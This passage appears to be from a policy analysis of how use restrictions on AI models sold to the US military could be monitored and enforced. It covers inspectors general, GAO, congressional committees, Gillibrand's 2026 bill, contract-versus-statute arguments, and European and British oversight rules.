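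The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political pressure than the drafts, but still some. Hegseth has described limits built into commercial models as "ideological constraints", and an official who shared that view might count a model's refusal to profile citizens against it in these tests.

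The new definition of "government usage context" could affect usage monitoring more directly. It covers records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works or support an important inference about its nonpublic activities. Tillipman had proposed a similar test for deciding which data needs protection, and was pleased with the result. The protection makes sense, because patterns of use can reveal a planned operation. But the definition would probably also cover a monthly summary that reported three serious alerts for domestic surveillance, so a supplier could not assume it was free to collect even that information.

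The clause does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements such as the Pentagon's $200 million awards, but it could apply when a military office orders AI through a GSA master contract.

### What public inspectors can already see

Several public bodies can already inspect the military's records, including classified ones, without a supplier's permission. Their powers are much broader than any that a supplier is known to have negotiated.

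| Body | What it can inspect | Where its access stops |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Records available to the department, under the Inspector General Act | The defense secretary can block inquiries into intelligence or operational plans on national security grounds |
| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agencies' records of their activities and spending, and many contractors' records | It cannot sue for records on activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence |
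| Congressional committees | Testimony, classified briefings and documents, with a power of subpoena | A subpoena needs the committee's authority, and one member's letter compels nothing |
| Weapons reviewers | A new weapon's design, tests and intended use | They do not check each later use, and may never see software that nobody classes as a weapon |

The inspector general could gather far more evidence about the analyst than OpenAI's classifiers provide. Besides the forty requests, investigators could demand the finished file, the contract for the phone records and any court order. They could also question the analyst's supervisor and read the legal opinion the agency relied on. They could therefore distinguish the analyst from a colleague who typed the same requests with a judge's approval.

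A right to read records helps only if someone has kept them. Without logs, investigators would have to rely on witnesses and whatever files remained. They would also need a reason to investigate. A supplier that cannot see how its system is used is unlikely to give them one, so the first hint would probably have to come from a user's colleague or a journalist.

The inspector general also works inside the department under the secretary's general supervision, and the president can remove whoever holds the post. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. If the secretary blocks an inquiry, the inspector general must inform Congress within 30 days and the secretary must then give reasons, so Congress would at least know about the dispute.

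GAO is more independent of the Pentagon because it works for Congress. Federal law generally requires prototype agreements like those of 2025 to let GAO examine the company's records if payments exceed $5 million. However, examining Anthropic's records would not give GAO a log of military prompts on classified networks, because Anthropic never received one. GAO would have to seek the log from the Pentagon under its separate powers over agencies.

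GAO employs more than 3,000 people, so it could probably spare the five or so reviewers that a good classifier would require. Getting the classifier installed, finding reviewers with the right clearances and securing continuous access would be harder. GAO normally examines a programme over months and then publishes a report, whereas this job would require a permanent team on the network.

Committees depend more on what the department chooses to tell them. However, a committee could subpoena the eight classified-network agreements, whose terms Senator Warren could only request by letter.

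Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, although it has not ratified the protocol. Because these reviews take place before a weapon is used, they can establish that a targeting system needs a person to approve each strike, but not whether an officer actually considered each target.

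None of these bodies has a general duty to tell a supplier that the military broke a use restriction. If the inspector general confirmed the analyst's misconduct in a classified report, the supplier might still not know it had a claim for breach of contract.

### Bills that would limit use

On 2 June 2026 Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would turn limits like Anthropic's into law for every model the Pentagon uses. The bill would bar the Pentagon from letting AI select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons. It would also place detailed restrictions on analysing Americans and on autonomous weapons.

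The surveillance section lists what the Pentagon may not use AI to do to an American in the United States, including matching the person's identity across datasets, mapping their routine or contacts, giving them a threat score and compiling a dossier. It mostly avoids the word "surveillance", whose meaning caused trouble in OpenAI's contract. The analyst's forty requests match several items on the list. The restriction covers any "information concerning a United States person", so it would apply even if the agency had lawfully bought the phone records.

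The one-off phone search that OpenAI's contract might not prohibit would be harder to defend under the bill, because the bill also covers a query meant to identify a person across datasets.

The drafting is seriously ambiguous about how much of the list the exception at the end covers. The exception is for activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has "a lawful and documented predicate", meaning a recorded legal reason. It could apply only to the last item, selecting someone for investigation, or to the whole list. If it applies only to the last item, an investigator with a court order to trace a suspect's phone might be unable to use AI to do so. The broader reading is more practical and probably closer to what the drafters wanted, but they should have put the exception in a separate sentence.

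Other exceptions cover cybersecurity, people who consent, and specific, credible threats to personnel, facilities or operations. An agency could try to stretch the threat exception, but it would have to point to a particular threat. A general interest in who attends protests near military bases would not be enough.

The weapons section addresses the Pentagon's complaint that a commander under attack might have to call a supplier for permission. It bans most autonomous weapons but allows systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against fast or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they select equipment, not people, as targets. An officer facing a swarm of drones could use such a system without asking anyone. For other autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could ask Congress to approve a named system for three years.

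The bill would still allow a model to rank targets for a person to approve. It requires an identified decision-maker with enough training and information, but sets no minimum time for a decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that operators have time to think, according to Axios. An officer could approve 200 targets in less than 17 minutes and still comply with that rule. It would set a very low standard of human control, but an auditor could check compliance from the time stamps.

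Gillibrand's bill would also create some of the records that inspectors need. Before the military deployed AI for targeting support, domestic analysis or another "high-consequence" purpose, a senior official would have to ensure that its logs could support an investigation. The department would normally notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of such AI, but in extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours afterwards.

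These logging rules apply to applications that go through the approval process. An analyst might misuse a general office assistant that nobody had approved for domestic analysis, and its logs could be poor. The committees would learn what kinds of application the Pentagon had deployed, but would not routinely see individual requests. The bill also creates no outside auditor and gives suppliers no right to be told about violations.

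The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it, according to the official text (U.S. Senate, *S. 4656*, 2026). There was no public sign of further progress by early December. Her October bill with Banks, like the June one, requires suppliers to report on security incidents and model behaviour, with the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines. Vincent's account of it mentions no limits on surveillance or weapons. Banks, a Republican, backed the reporting requirements, probably because they place more demands on AI companies than on the Pentagon.

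Advocates had hoped Congress would put stronger safeguards in the annual defence authorization act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, wanted more openness about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and better testing before deployment. In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a much milder measure, apparently for the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon give AI contractors voluntary guidance on spies and other insider threats, and expressly lets them ignore it. Banks has also promoted a reporting requirement as part of the defence act, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Neither measure would restrict how the military uses AI, and by early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted either.

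### Statute or contract

Tillipman objects to leaving these questions to contracts because a statute involves public debate, lasts longer than a contract and binds people who never signed one. OpenAI's March changes illustrate her concern, since the public learned of them from a chief executive's post on X. The administration is also cutting back the standard purchasing rules, which leaves each company more to negotiate alone.

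Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion the day before Anthropic's deadline. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) argues that the military may choose what to buy and a company what to sell, but that their bargaining power should not determine the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon can remove a limit by threatening a company's contract, Castro writes, everyone will treat the limit as negotiable.

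A statute could also forbid the Pentagon from using any AI to compile a file on a citizen. No supplier can prevent this by itself, because the Pentagon could use an open-weight model or several suppliers' models in turn.

A ban passed by Congress would also strengthen existing contracts. Google and OpenAI let the Pentagon use their models for lawful purposes, so a banned use would fall outside that permission without renegotiation. OpenAI's classifier could block a request for that use without blocking a lawful one, and Google's reported promise not to veto "lawful" decisions would no longer cover it. The government would still interpret the statute first, perhaps in a secret legal opinion, but it would have to justify the use despite a specific prohibition instead of relying on the absence of one.

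Congress has not passed such a law. Anthropic's two bans were in force before the June bill existed, and OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new surveillance language within three days of publishing their first version. A company that waited for Congress would have sold its model without limits in the meantime.

Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German army, makes a broader case for contracts in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). She calls procurement both an interim measure until binding rules exist and a lasting way to settle details that general laws cannot cover. Engineers choose a system's training data and its means of human oversight early, and changing them later is expensive. A government can influence these choices by stating its requirements before it awards a contract.

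She proposes excluding bidders that don't meet the laws of war and giving extra points for features such as auditability. The contract would also require the manufacturer to accept a new weapons review when an update or retraining substantially changed the system. This is a practical use of a government's buying power, and the review requirement is well suited to AI models, which suppliers replace several times a year.

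However, her proposal depends on the government wanting the limits. The contracts she describes give the state rights against the manufacturer, while Anthropic wanted its customer to accept limits. In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to remove restrictions and reward companies that didn't insist on them. To keep its limits in that market, a supplier needs either a statute or a product that the military can't easily replace.

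Castro would keep some technical safeguards even with better laws. He compares them to the fail-safes and operating limits that contractors impose in aerospace and other dangerous industries, and sees them as a backstop to the military's own oversight. The Pentagon could accept the safeguards more easily if they enforced rules made by Congress, because the supplier would no longer be choosing the rules.

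### What Europe and Britain offer

European rules on military purchasing mostly concern what a supplier must prove about its product. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommends that armed forces write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before inviting bids. It also recommends that governments publish what they expect on error rates, documentation, testing and traceability, and keep enough expertise to check suppliers' claims themselves.

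These are recommendations. Goussac and Boulanin had difficulty establishing how the states they studied carry out their existing commitments on responsible military AI. Britain and France have adopted national principles. A principle such as traceability could lead a ministry to demand good logs from its supplier, but it does not by itself give the supplier a right to read them. Mistral's agreement with the French armed forces may contain a more specific rule, but its text is secret.

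The European Union's AI Act sets a firmer rule on records for civilian AI. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require a defence ministry to keep a targeting system's logs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions binds Britain, France and Germany, but it does not require them to keep a register of later uses.

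Britain has an independent public inspector for part of this work. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how intelligence agencies, the police and other public bodies use surveillance powers, and the commissioner's inspectors can examine secret records. If a British agency used a model to search a large set of personal data held under a warrant, the inspectors could ask who ran the search and why, and check the requests against the warrant. They would not need the supplier's logs or permission. But their remit comes from surveillance law, so it does not cover how an officer approves targets in a war.
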